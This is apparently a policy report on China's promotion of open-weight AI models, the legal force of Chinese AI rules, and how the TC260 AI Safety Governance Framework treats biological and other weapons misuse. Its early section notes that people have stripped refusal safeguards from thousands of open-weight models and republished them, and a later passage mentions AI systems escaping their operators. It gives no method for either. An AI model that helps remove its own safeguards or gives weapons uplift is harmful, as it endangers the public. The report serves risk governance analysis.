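# China's promotion of open-source AI and its treatment of weapons misuse risk

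## Open weights, biological misuse and the force of Chinese rules

The strongest AI models that anyone can download and run now come mostly from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. The Chinese state encourages such releases. Chinese safety documents list as risks both the spread of downloadable models and the help that AI might give someone seeking a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The best known of these documents is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published in September 2024 and revised a year later. Whether any Chinese rule stops a company from publishing a model because of the model's biological capabilities depends as much on the documents' legal rank as on their wording.

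### Publishing a model and renting it out

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as defining a model's behaviour and as the product of a very expensive training process. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, and publishing them is called a weight release. The usual term in Chinese policy is "open source" (开源), which many people elsewhere also use, although most such releases leave out the training data and much of the code.

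A company can also keep the file, run the model on its own machines and sell access. Users send questions through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model) and receive only the answers. The company can screen questions and answers, limit or close accounts, and repair a fault for every user at once. However, providers see only a narrow part of what customers do with the answers, and people have misused hosted models too, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI.

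The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sets out seven steps of openness, from a model that its developer keeps wholly private to one published with its data and code and no restrictions on use. The weights first become downloadable at the fifth step. A company can take that step whenever it likes but can never undo it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but people who have already saved copies can keep them and post them elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

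Tse and colleagues point out that once people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer cannot detect a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. Developers can embed identifying marks in a model, but these last less well in a published model than in a hosted one. The remaining methods are indirect, such as watching how people abuse comparable hosted models and guessing that the same happens elsewhere. A regulator in Beijing is similarly limited. It has leverage over the company before publication but very little over the copies afterwards, especially those abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the safety of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries because the models cross borders and no single developer controls them.

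Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. When the company hosts the model, its own filters and account checks provide further protection. In a published model, the refusals exist only in the file, and anyone who has the file can change them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and defences can at most make this laborious. The largest models are harder to alter because running and modifying them takes serious computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues place the risk from frontier models mainly with well-resourced actors. But they also acknowledge that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else to download.

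Keeping harmful material out of a model's training data is a more lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse requests, because it leaves less for anyone to restore later. Bengio and colleagues report that this can work ten times better against tampering than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. The protection is still partial, since a user can give the model the missing information.

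The same experts think the benefits of releasing a model too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of small languages can afford to adapt it. The decision is harder for more capable models, and biology is one of the fields where their capabilities cause the most worry.

### Two kinds of biological concern

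Biological misuse here means using a model to help make, obtain or use a biological weapon. Two quite different kinds of model raise this concern.

A general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, learns mostly from text. It could aid a weapons attempt by putting published science in context and helping a user work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Such practical know-how used to come mainly from laboratory experience. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

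Whether this would get anyone closer to a weapon is much less certain. Early studies found little or no difference between people who had a model and people who had only the internet, but the studies were small and the models soon went out of date. A later study found that a model helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks. Researchers have to use stand-ins because testing the real tasks could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments keep much of the relevant evidence classified. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models under additional safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic described theirs as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the danger was real. Experts also disagree about whether such models help novices or trained people more.

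A biological design model learns from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and it predicts or proposes biological molecules, which is useful for drug and vaccine research. The same model could also propose something harmful, possibly something that does not exist in nature. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have already used such a model to generate a substantially modified virus from scratch, though that virus infects bacteria and not people. Many designs fail, and somebody still has to make and test them in a laboratory, so the model alone is far from enough to produce a weapon.

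Few of these models have safeguards. In one survey that the report cites, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. As a precaution, developers can leave data on dangerous pathogens out of the training set.

The two kinds of model are starting to be used together, because general models working as agents can now operate specialised design tools for users who could not do so themselves. They still pose different regulatory problems. A rule about what chatbots may tell the public suits a model that writes sentences but applies poorly, if at all, to one that produces protein sequences. A rule about laboratories and pathogen samples may not cover either kind.

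### What binds whom in China

Chinese authorities issue many documents about AI, and accounts in English tend to call very different ones "regulations". Three statutes are enough to classify most of them. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) determines who may make law and whose text prevails. Its *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) determines who may prescribe penalties, and its *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) covers technical standards. The table runs from most to least binding.

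| Instrument | Who issues it | What a breach means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Any penalty; only a statute can create a crime or allow detention |
| State Council regulation | The State Council (the cabinet) | Fines, confiscation, loss of licences, closure |
| Ministry rule | A ministry or similar central agency, alone or with others | Penalties within the limits of higher law; where there is no higher law, a warning, public criticism or a capped fine |
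| Mandatory standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | A ban on supplying the product or service; civil liability; penalties under product and consumer law |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standardisation authority | Nothing, unless the company has announced that it follows the standard |
| TC260 guidance | The committee itself | Nothing |
| Policy plan | Party leadership, legislature, State Council or ministries | Nothing; officials answer for carrying it out |
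| Diplomatic text | The government, addressing other governments | Nothing |

Under Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law, only the types of document in the first three rows (statutes, regulations and rules) may create an administrative penalty. Even a mandatory standard depends on statutes for its force.

Much of China's AI-specific regulation is in that third row. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took the lead with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and synthetic media in 2022, both issued jointly with other ministries. The Interim Measures of 2023, which govern generative AI services offered to the public, are also a ministry rule. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may only carry out what higher law or a State Council decision or order provides for, and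 without such a basis it may not add to anyone's obligations. A ministry would therefore need that basis to forbid the publication of certain weights.

The form of a Chinese government document is a more reliable guide to its legal force than the name of its issuer. The State Council makes binding regulations, but it also publishes plans that do not bind companies, such as the 2017 AI development plan. A State Council regulation takes effect through an order signed by the premier, and a ministry rule takes effect through an order signed by the head of the ministry.

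Besides GB and GB/T, Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System* lists a third code for standards, GB/Z, which covers guiding technical documents. Recommended standards are voluntary, but under Articles 27 and 36 of the Standardization Law, a company that announces that it follows a standard must meet it and is liable in civil law if it does not. A binding rule can also adopt a recommended standard by reference, which makes compliance with the standard a legal requirement. Committees such as TC260 draft standards, but TC260 issued the AI Safety Governance Framework under its own name as guidance, so a company that disregards it breaks no law. A company may still prefer to comply if it depends on the goodwill of regulators who take the document seriously. That pressure could be considerable, but the text does not show how strong it is.

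China's state plans bind officials. On 12 March 2026 the legislature approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The same day it passed a statute on how the state makes and carries out such plans, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) describes the plan as setting out the state's strategic intent, fixing the government's priorities and guiding the conduct of social actors. The new statute gives the government's priorities some legal force. Local and sectoral plans must now fit the national one, and officials who fail to carry it out can face legal penalties, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026), which also finds the standards of accountability too vague to be effective yet. So when a plan favours a technology, officials are under pressure to promote it, but a company that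 declines to take part breaks no rule.

Diplomatic texts have the least legal force. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, is a statement of its position to other governments. A treaty that China has ratified does bind the state, but a weapons treaty applies to companies mainly through the domestic law that implements it.

### Three questions and three invented releases

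For any of these documents there are three things to ask:

1. Does it bind? That is, does a developer who ignores it face a legal consequence?
2. Does it cover weight release? Many rules apply to "providing a service" or to "exporting", and putting a file on a public website may or may not count as either.
3. Is biology its ground? Would the rule apply in the same way to a model that knew no biology at all?

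A rule that restricts the release of large or commercially valuable models can stop a biologically dangerous release by accident, but it will also stop harmless models of the same size and let small dangerous ones through. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 could have this effect, because it would require export licences for the weights of some large models.

Three hypothetical releases illustrate the answers. In each, a company in China posts a model's weights on a public site where anyone, in China or abroad, can download them. Whether the company also runs a hosted service is a separate question.

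| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | General | General | Biological design |
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 7 billion |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 80 billion | No separate figure |
| Training data | 40 trillion tokens | 50 trillion tokens | 9 trillion tokens of sequence data, viruses included |
| Other features | Outside every global top ten; strong on virology questions | None specified | None specified |

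A token is a small chunk of text or, for Model C, of biological sequence. "Active" parameters are the share of a large model's parameters used to process any one token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the active number largely determines how much computation each token takes. At one byte per parameter, Model A is about one terabyte and Model B about two and a half, so both need expensive servers. Model C is about 7 gigabytes and would fit on a good gaming graphics card.

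The usual argument for releasing Model A's weights is that a release adds little risk if better models are already available, and Tse and colleagues would ask only for lighter measures when a model is well below the frontier. But general rankings do not measure virology, and a model can be mediocre overall yet very good at it. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can accumulate over successive releases. A rule based on biological risk should cover Model A, even though one based on overall performance would not.

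Model B is larger than Model A on every measure, and its description includes nothing about biology. If a rule covers Model B but not Model A, the likely reason is size.

Model C is far smaller than the other two models and the most directly connected to biology. Its developer left data on viruses in the training set, so it lacks the one protection that would have lasted after release. It is also not the kind of AI most people have in mind when they write rules about chatbots or very large models.

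## How and why the Chinese state promotes open-source AI

The Chinese state encourages companies to publish AI models but does not require them to. The encouragement appears mainly in plans for officials and in texts for other governments, which do not bind companies. It began as support for open-source software, long before the current generation of AI. The term "open source" is now used more loosely for models than it was for software.

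### What "open source" covers

In software, open source generally means that the developer publishes the source code and anyone may use, study, change and share it. Chinese AI policy uses the term without defining it. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (China's State Council, 2025), which set out the "AI Plus" initiative for spreading AI through the economy, applies the term to models, tools and datasets but does not list what a developer must publish or what a licence must allow.

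*Open-Source AI* (Jia, Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which researchers from Alibaba and three universities wrote with guidance from Shanghai's industry and internet authorities, gives a fuller definition. It describes open-source AI as publishing components such as software, tools, frameworks, models and datasets so that others can use them or develop them further, as opposed to supplying only a finished product or service. The definition does not require a developer to publish every component, so a company that releases weights but keeps its training data secret still qualifies.

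Jia and colleagues argue that the four freedoms of open software (to use, study, modify and redistribute) fit AI poorly, because large models are so demanding that hardly anyone can exercise all four alone, and because the freedoms by themselves do little to drive innovation. They instead centre their account of open source on cooperation. This suits Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it also seems close to how officials use the term. A policy that favours "open source" in this loose sense also favours releasing weights, even if it never mentions them.

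### From software to models

The Chinese state has supported open-source software for about two decades. According to MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China, the government started several software alliances in the mid-2000s, and in 2014 the industry ministry backed OpenStack, a system for running cloud data centres. Much of this involved using and adapting software first developed elsewhere.

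In the 14th Five-Year Plan of 2021, the government also promised to support open-source communities in digital technology and to improve the legal and intellectual property systems around them, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It encouraged companies to open up source code, hardware designs and application services, but did not include AI models in that list.

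Two more specialised plans came out later that year. In one, the industry ministry set a target of two or three globally influential open-source communities by 2025. The ministry also counted the creation of the OpenAtom Foundation, China's first home-grown open-source foundation, as a major accomplishment, according to the technology blog Interconnected. The other, a national plan for "informatization" (roughly, the spread of digital technology), included open-source communities for AI and open frameworks for developing it, according to a post on a mailing list of ΕΕΛΛΑΚ (2022), a Greek open-source organisation. Frameworks are the software people use to build and train models. Planners at this stage seem to have been thinking more about such tools than about finished models.

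The Chinese company DeepSeek released two models with downloadable weights, V3 at the end of 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Jia and colleagues regard these releases as a turning point. They argue that the field had until then treated AI largely as a contest in which companies accumulated data and computing power and kept their methods secret. DeepSeek was evidence that a developer with limited resources could build a very strong model, and many people concluded that competition was not the only way to make progress.

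The January release created demand abroad for a Chinese open model, so officials could now use open source in diplomacy as well as in domestic software policy. By the end of August 2025, both the Global AI Governance Action Plan and the AI Plus opinions had passages on open-source AI. In its annual work report in March 2026, the government credited Chinese models with leading the global open-source AI ecosystem, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

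The timing suggests that DeepSeek mattered, but neither the Action Plan nor the opinions mention the company. Chinese open models were already doing well before R1. Jia and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen had been the leading base for modified models worldwide since October 2024. So DeepSeek probably mainly drew attention to a strength China already had.

### Instructions for officials

The most concrete instructions are in the AI Plus opinions, which the State Council sent to every provincial government and central ministry and published on 26 August 2025. Under item 11, these bodies should support open-source AI communities, encourage people to pool and open up models, tools and datasets, and develop high-quality projects with international influence. They should also find ways to evaluate and reward open-source contributions, and support companies, universities and research institutes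 in finding new uses for open source. The opinions do not require any of these organisations to release anything.

A separate item on security covers opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and provides for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Neither this item nor item 11 sets any condition on open release.

The 15th Five-Year Plan has less on the subject. In *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, the chapter on digital technology in the economy has one sentence about strengthening the open-source ecosystem and its supporting mechanisms. A box on AI Plus adds a promise to speed up the development of open-source technology and communities that are open to the world. The next chapter has a section on regulation, with plans for better AI laws, algorithm registration, security assessment and risk management over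 a system's whole life, but it does not mention open models.

Commentators differ on how strongly the plan backs AI. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, while *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the business magazine Caixin, finds the tone remarkably subdued. The plan's commitment to open source is fairly modest, at a few lines in 62 chapters, and Chorzempa points out that nothing in the plan stops a developer such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed.

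An official with these instructions would have reason to welcome all three of the invented releases, and perhaps Model C most of all. The 15th Five-Year Plan's scientific priorities include developing bioengineering design software and closer work between AI and the life sciences. The AI Plus opinions favour scientific models, open scientific datasets and the use of AI in biomanufacturing. A biological design model with public weights would serve several of these aims. The passages make no exception for models trained on viruses.

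### Messages to other governments

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) came out at the 2025 World AI Conference, a month before the AI Plus opinions. Its 13 items include proposals for governments, companies, researchers and international organisations. Item 5, on open source, proposes cross-border communities, secure and reliable platforms, and wider sharing of technical documentation. It also proposes a compliance system for open source and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, but does not specify what either would contain.

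Item 5 of the plan supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", a phrase that could let governments withhold some technology. A government could treat a model trained on dangerous viruses as sensitive. But the plan doesn't define the term, and a government could just as easily apply it to technology with commercial or military value.

Most of the safety content is in item 10. It covers timely risk assessment, different treatment for different levels of risk, a system for testing AI, and the sharing of information about threats. It also proposes ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Tracing makes sense for hosted models but would do little about downloaded weights.

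The Action Plan never mentions weapons or biological risk. The closest it comes is listing "biodiversity" in item 7 as an environmental field in which AI might help. Its general language about "misuse and abuse" could cover an attempt to make a weapon.

Premier Li Qiang also said at the conference that China actively promoted open source and was willing to work with other countries on software and hardware, China Daily reported. The organisers launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative, which combines joint development with respect for intellectual property and the "responsible" use of AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

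A year later Xi Jinping opened the same conference in person. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" as part of the first of his four points, on innovation. In his second point, on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in order to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. He did not connect these risks with open source, and did not mention weapons or biology.

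The endorsement followed speculation that Chinese companies would soon have to stop publishing their models because of the cost of training them and the growing risk of releasing them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes this speculation in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* and takes the speech as a sign that China is not ready to give up open source. But she also expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. In *Regulating open source* (2026), from Trivium China's newsletter, she adds that controls on distributing weights are possible. These are one analyst's forecasts, and Xi did not announce any such rules.

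Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in the same forum, mentions media reports that China might restrict access to its open models. She thinks it is unclear whether the reason would be safety or fear of losing valuable technology to foreigners. The difference matters for biological risk because a rule meant to prevent the loss of technology would cover whatever is valuable, whether or not it is dangerous.

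On the day of Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning agency) and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists eight areas, from data and computing power to ethics. The plan encourages countries to build international open-source communities together and to develop an open-source ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed", in the words of China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Lexis China's summary, *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), lists safety governance as a separate initiative.

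The most direct promise came from Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry, who spoke at the conference that day. He said that China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The other texts mostly deal with communities and ecosystems rather than the models themselves. But the models belong to companies, and a vice-minister's speech does not oblige any company to release them.

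### Money, computing power, platforms and credit

Most of the state's practical support is for AI in general, whether or not a developer open-sources its work. The AI Plus opinions provide for more public funding, long-term investment, government purchasing and ways of sharing investors' risk. Banks are also lending more. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports in DigiChina's forum on the plan that some large banks are aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

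The 15th Five-Year Plan promises national computing clusters, government purchases of computing services, leasing schemes and lower costs for smaller firms. A small company could likewise use this help to train either an open model or a closed one.

Shanghai's government aims to have 100 open-source businesses, more than 200 high-quality open-source projects, over 3 million developers and one or two communities with international influence by 2027, according to China Daily's *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025). The targets cover all open source, not just AI, but they could still give local officials a reason to allow a release rather than refuse it, since each new project helps them reach the total.

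The main Chinese site for sharing models is ModelScope, which Alibaba runs and works much like Hugging Face. Jia and colleagues report that it had more than 16 million developers and over 70,000 models in July 2025, and Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax all launch their models there first. Jia and colleagues also describe safety measures in the Chinese open-source community, including content reviews, codes of conduct and outside safety tests, but do not mention biological testing. Having a large platform inside China means regulators can instruct a company to remove a model, but this does not remove copies already downloaded.

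Academic credit is a smaller measure, but it is directly relevant to the decision to publish. The AI Plus opinions encourage universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credit and staff achievements. Biological design models often come from research groups, and a group with something like Model C would gain a career reason to publish it. The effect depends largely on how many universities adopt the measure, since it is voluntary.

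### The reasons for promotion

The AI Plus opinions set ambitious domestic targets for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), which are meant to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Free models help meet these targets because businesses can adapt them without paying for access or training their own. Jia and colleagues surveyed 1,136 developers, and 56% gave lower cost as a reason for choosing open models, while just under half mentioned easier deployment.

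The researchers recruited these developers through ModelScope and its user groups, so the sample probably leans heavily towards people who already like open source. Even so, only 15% said open source had brought major gains, while 34% reported slight gains and about half had seen almost none so far. A company with free weights still has to pay for computers and for engineers to make the model useful. Arcesati cautions more broadly that the plan's bet on AI is not guaranteed to succeed.

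US export controls are a less direct reason. They limit China's supply of advanced chips, so it is wasteful for many companies to train similar models from scratch. If one company publishes a good model, the others can adapt it with far less computing power. Item 5 of the Action Plan links sharing with avoiding "redundant investment and resource waste", but it does not mention chips, so the link to export controls is a reasonable inference.

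The 15th Five-Year Plan also complicates this argument. Schaefer explains in DigiChina's forum on the plan that the government is responding to chip controls by trying to get more out of its existing hardware. It wants organisations to move to large public cloud services, since many small data centres compete for the same scarce chips and use them less efficiently. By her figures, only about 28% of computing in China is in the cloud, compared with 60% in the United States. Open weights make it easier for organisations to stay on their own machines, but cloud companies can host open models too, so the two policies can coexist. Still, a chip shortage is a better reason for Chinese developers to share models with each other than with the whole world.

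Influence in developing countries is a better explanation for that. Chinese open models often cost less than American ones, and NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) says they have especially wide appeal in the developing world. The AI Plus opinions call AI an international public good and combine open source with help for poorer countries. In *A new paradigm*, a state media commentary, Liu (2025), a scholar at Fudan University, argues that cross-border open-source communities would give these countries a realistic way to take part in AI development. Schaefer, less generously, sees a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology.

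But weights alone do little to make users dependent, since anyone who downloads them can keep them and run them on non-Chinese hardware. Any lasting dependence would have to come from related goods and services, such as cloud services, chips, updates and training. Xi's offers to developing countries in July 2026 were of this kind and included no models. He promised 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

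The diplomacy may not work either. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, at the time of the 2026 conference. Schaefer thinks its offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, which had little success, but she will not be convinced until a broader range of countries joins.

Open source is also a way to compete with American companies, whose best models are mostly closed. According to Caixin's commentary, Chinese developers had seven of the world's 28 strongest language models in March 2026 and owe their global market share to low costs and open source. Zheng (2026) reports in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, written for the German broadcaster DW, that Beijing also uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" as political arguments for its vision of global governance.

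The United States differs less from China than that argument suggests. Chorzempa points out that the US government's AI Action Plan also favours open models and is more explicit about their strategic value. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets millions of downloads a month, which shows that American companies can compete for the same users.

This motive also depends on China being behind. A company that trails its rivals can win users by giving its model away, but a leading company would lose its advantage by doing so. Schaefer expects closed models to become more tempting to Chinese firms as training costs rise and they need the revenue. The government may also be starting to hedge. Its draft export catalogue of October 2026 would require licences to export some model weights, though it would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

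The last reason, that openness makes AI safer, has the weakest support. The idea comes from software, where more people reading the code can find more faults. Open weights do help outside researchers study a model, but repairs do not reach every copy, and with biological misuse there may be no fault to repair. A model that is very good at solving problems in virology is working as its developer intended, and publishing it gives that ability to everyone.

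Chinese developers also seem to have doubts about the safety of open source. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, 61% thought that open source helped with safety at least sometimes, the lowest figure for any of the six benefits listed. Some 43% cited better control of security risks as a reason for choosing closed models, while 32% cited it as a reason for choosing open ones. Respondents most often named unknown safety risks (37%) when asked what was holding open-source AI back. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so some respondents may have been thinking of hackers or data leaks. Still, one might have expected a group this favourable to open source to defend its safety more strongly.

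The government itself rarely uses the argument. The Action Plan proposes safety guidelines for open-source communities, and the 2026 cooperation plan aims for a secure and well-governed ecosystem. Both imply that open source needs additional work to be safe.

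## How the AI Safety Governance Framework treats weapons misuse and open release

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official Chinese account of AI risks, and it covers both weapons misuse and open models. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The first two versions treat weapons misuse and open release as separate problems with separate remedies. Version 1.0 does not advise withholding a model's weights because of its biological capabilities, and analysts have reported no such advice in version 2.0.

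### Authors, readers and legal force

The Framework carries TC260's name, but a much larger group wrote it. The Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work on version 2.0, and the national computer emergency response centre brought together research institutes and companies to draft it, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in their Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, that the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. Alibaba releases the open Qwen models, so it had a commercial stake in how the drafters treated open release.

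TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is guidance and creates no legal duty. It lists what developers, service providers, users and the government "should" do, and sets no penalty for those who do not. Geopolitechs calls it a toolbox, not a hard law.

The guidance could still lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulation much faster. They cite the labelling of AI-generated content, for which China had standards in force within little more than a year of version 1.0. According to Geopolitechs, however, the internet regulator has become more cautious since issuing its rules on generative AI, and the yearly updates let it stay influential without making new binding law.

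Both accounts may be right, but about different risks. Labelling helps the authorities control information, and Sheehan and Singer consider control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The quick adoption of a labelling standard is therefore weak evidence that a standard on weapons misuse will follow.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They note that version 2.0 came out at a domestic cybersecurity event and not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different initiative. However, TC260 published the first two versions with official English translations, and it presented the first as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework is better evidence of what officials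 worry about than a text written to impress foreigners would be.

TC260 prepared version 3.0, the current version, with the regulator's data and technology centre, a state institute for cyberspace research and others, according to the official announcement carried in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The announcement describes an updated list of risks and adjusted countermeasures on the same basic plan, but does not mention weapons or open models. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, adds that the new version puts more weight on grading risks and matching measures to the grade. Neither account shows whether version 3.0 kept, changed or dropped version 2.0's passages on weapons and open models.

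### Weapons in the first two versions

The AI Safety Governance Framework has listed weapons misuse as a risk since its first version. Version 2.0 kept the risk and mainly changed the explanation of how such misuse could happen and who might do it.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons |
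| Weapons | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles, cyber weapons | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles |
| Place in the classification | Risks in AI applications, under "real-world risks" | Among the real-world threats |
| Route to harm | AI greatly lowers the ability a person needs | Training data and retrieval tools supply knowledge; existing controls weaken |
| Likely culprits | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists |
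| What they endanger | National, economic and public health security | Peace and security in all regions |

"Dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses. Sheehan and Singer and others use the usual abbreviation CBRN for this part of the Framework, but neither list includes radiological weapons, which use radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The lists include missiles, which CBRN leaves out. These differences don't affect biological weapons, which both the lists and CBRN cover.

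Version 1.0 of the framework addresses weapons in a single sentence, which also covers cyber weapons. It says that AI could greatly reduce what non-experts need in order to design, synthesise, acquire and use a weapon, but does not explain how. The sentence could apply equally to a chatbot that teaches laboratory technique or a design tool that proposes a toxin.

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), published in China Daily, quotes Version 2.0's fuller explanation at some length. According to the framework, developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up outside documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to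 learn about such weapons, and even to design, make and use them, which would weaken "existing control regimes".

The framework seems to argue that those regimes have long kept weapons rare partly by restricting who can get the relevant materials and expertise. A model that supplies the expertise to anyone leaves only the other restrictions in place. This argument is more careful than the one in version 1.0, and it applies even if the model can do no more than a good library and a patient expert could.

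Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. If this is inevitable, every large general model, including Models A and B, has some of that knowledge. The practical question is then how much a particular model knows and how well it can apply it, and answering that would require testing.

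The explanation fits chatbots much better than biological design models such as Model C, which learned from sequences rather than a broad collection of text. The words "capabilities" and "design" are broad enough to cover Model C, but the drafters' reasoning is about access to knowledge. Version 2.0 also has a separate warning about biology and genetics. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters feared new problems of research ethics as AI makes biological information more widely accessible. This warning is closer to Model C's subject, but it treats the problem as one of scientific ethics.

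TC260 published its own English text, so outside translators did not cause the differences between the two versions. Some of the English can still mislead. In the weapons heading, "loss of control" refers to knowledge about weapons. In discussions of AI, the phrase usually means that a system escapes its operators, a danger that version 2.0 also covers. The word 安全 in the Framework's title means both safety and security, which helps explain why a document on "AI safety" covers chip supplies and propaganda alongside weapons. Jiang's English describes terrorists acquiring "know-how", where Sheehan and Singer use "knowledge". "Know-how" suggests practical skill and "knowledge" might mean only facts, but the difference matters little because the heading covers both knowledge and capabilities.

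Version 1.0 of the framework listed terrorism separately from weapons, in an entry on crime that also covered gambling and drugs. Version 2.0 connected terrorism with weapons. This change in culprits could matter more because a terrorist group might recruit a trained biologist who needs help with only a few difficult steps, while a non-expert needs a great deal of help with ordinary laboratory work. A test that measures how much a model helps beginners could miss the risk from helping a trained biologist.

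Chinese scholars have also written about this risk. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by terrorist organisations and transnational criminal groups, following talks with the Brookings Institution and another foreign partner in Munich. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote one of the expert commentaries on version 2.0 of the framework, considered its attention to extreme risks, including weapons of mass destruction, one of its most important changes.

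Other parts of the government have been less consistent. The official white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but left out AI's role in biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. An arms control paper is the most obvious place to discuss biological weapons, so the omission suggests that the Framework's view had not spread far beyond the officials who deal with AI. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the AI regulator had returned to the subject, flagging risks where AI and biology meet.

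### Three separate worries about open models

Version 1.0 has little about the dangers of open models. The closest entry, on "model reuse", covers security flaws that can pass from a foundation model to the models built on it. Companies often build applications by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training an existing general model further for a particular purpose. The entry does not mention open source, and it would apply equally to closed models fine-tuned through the provider's own service.

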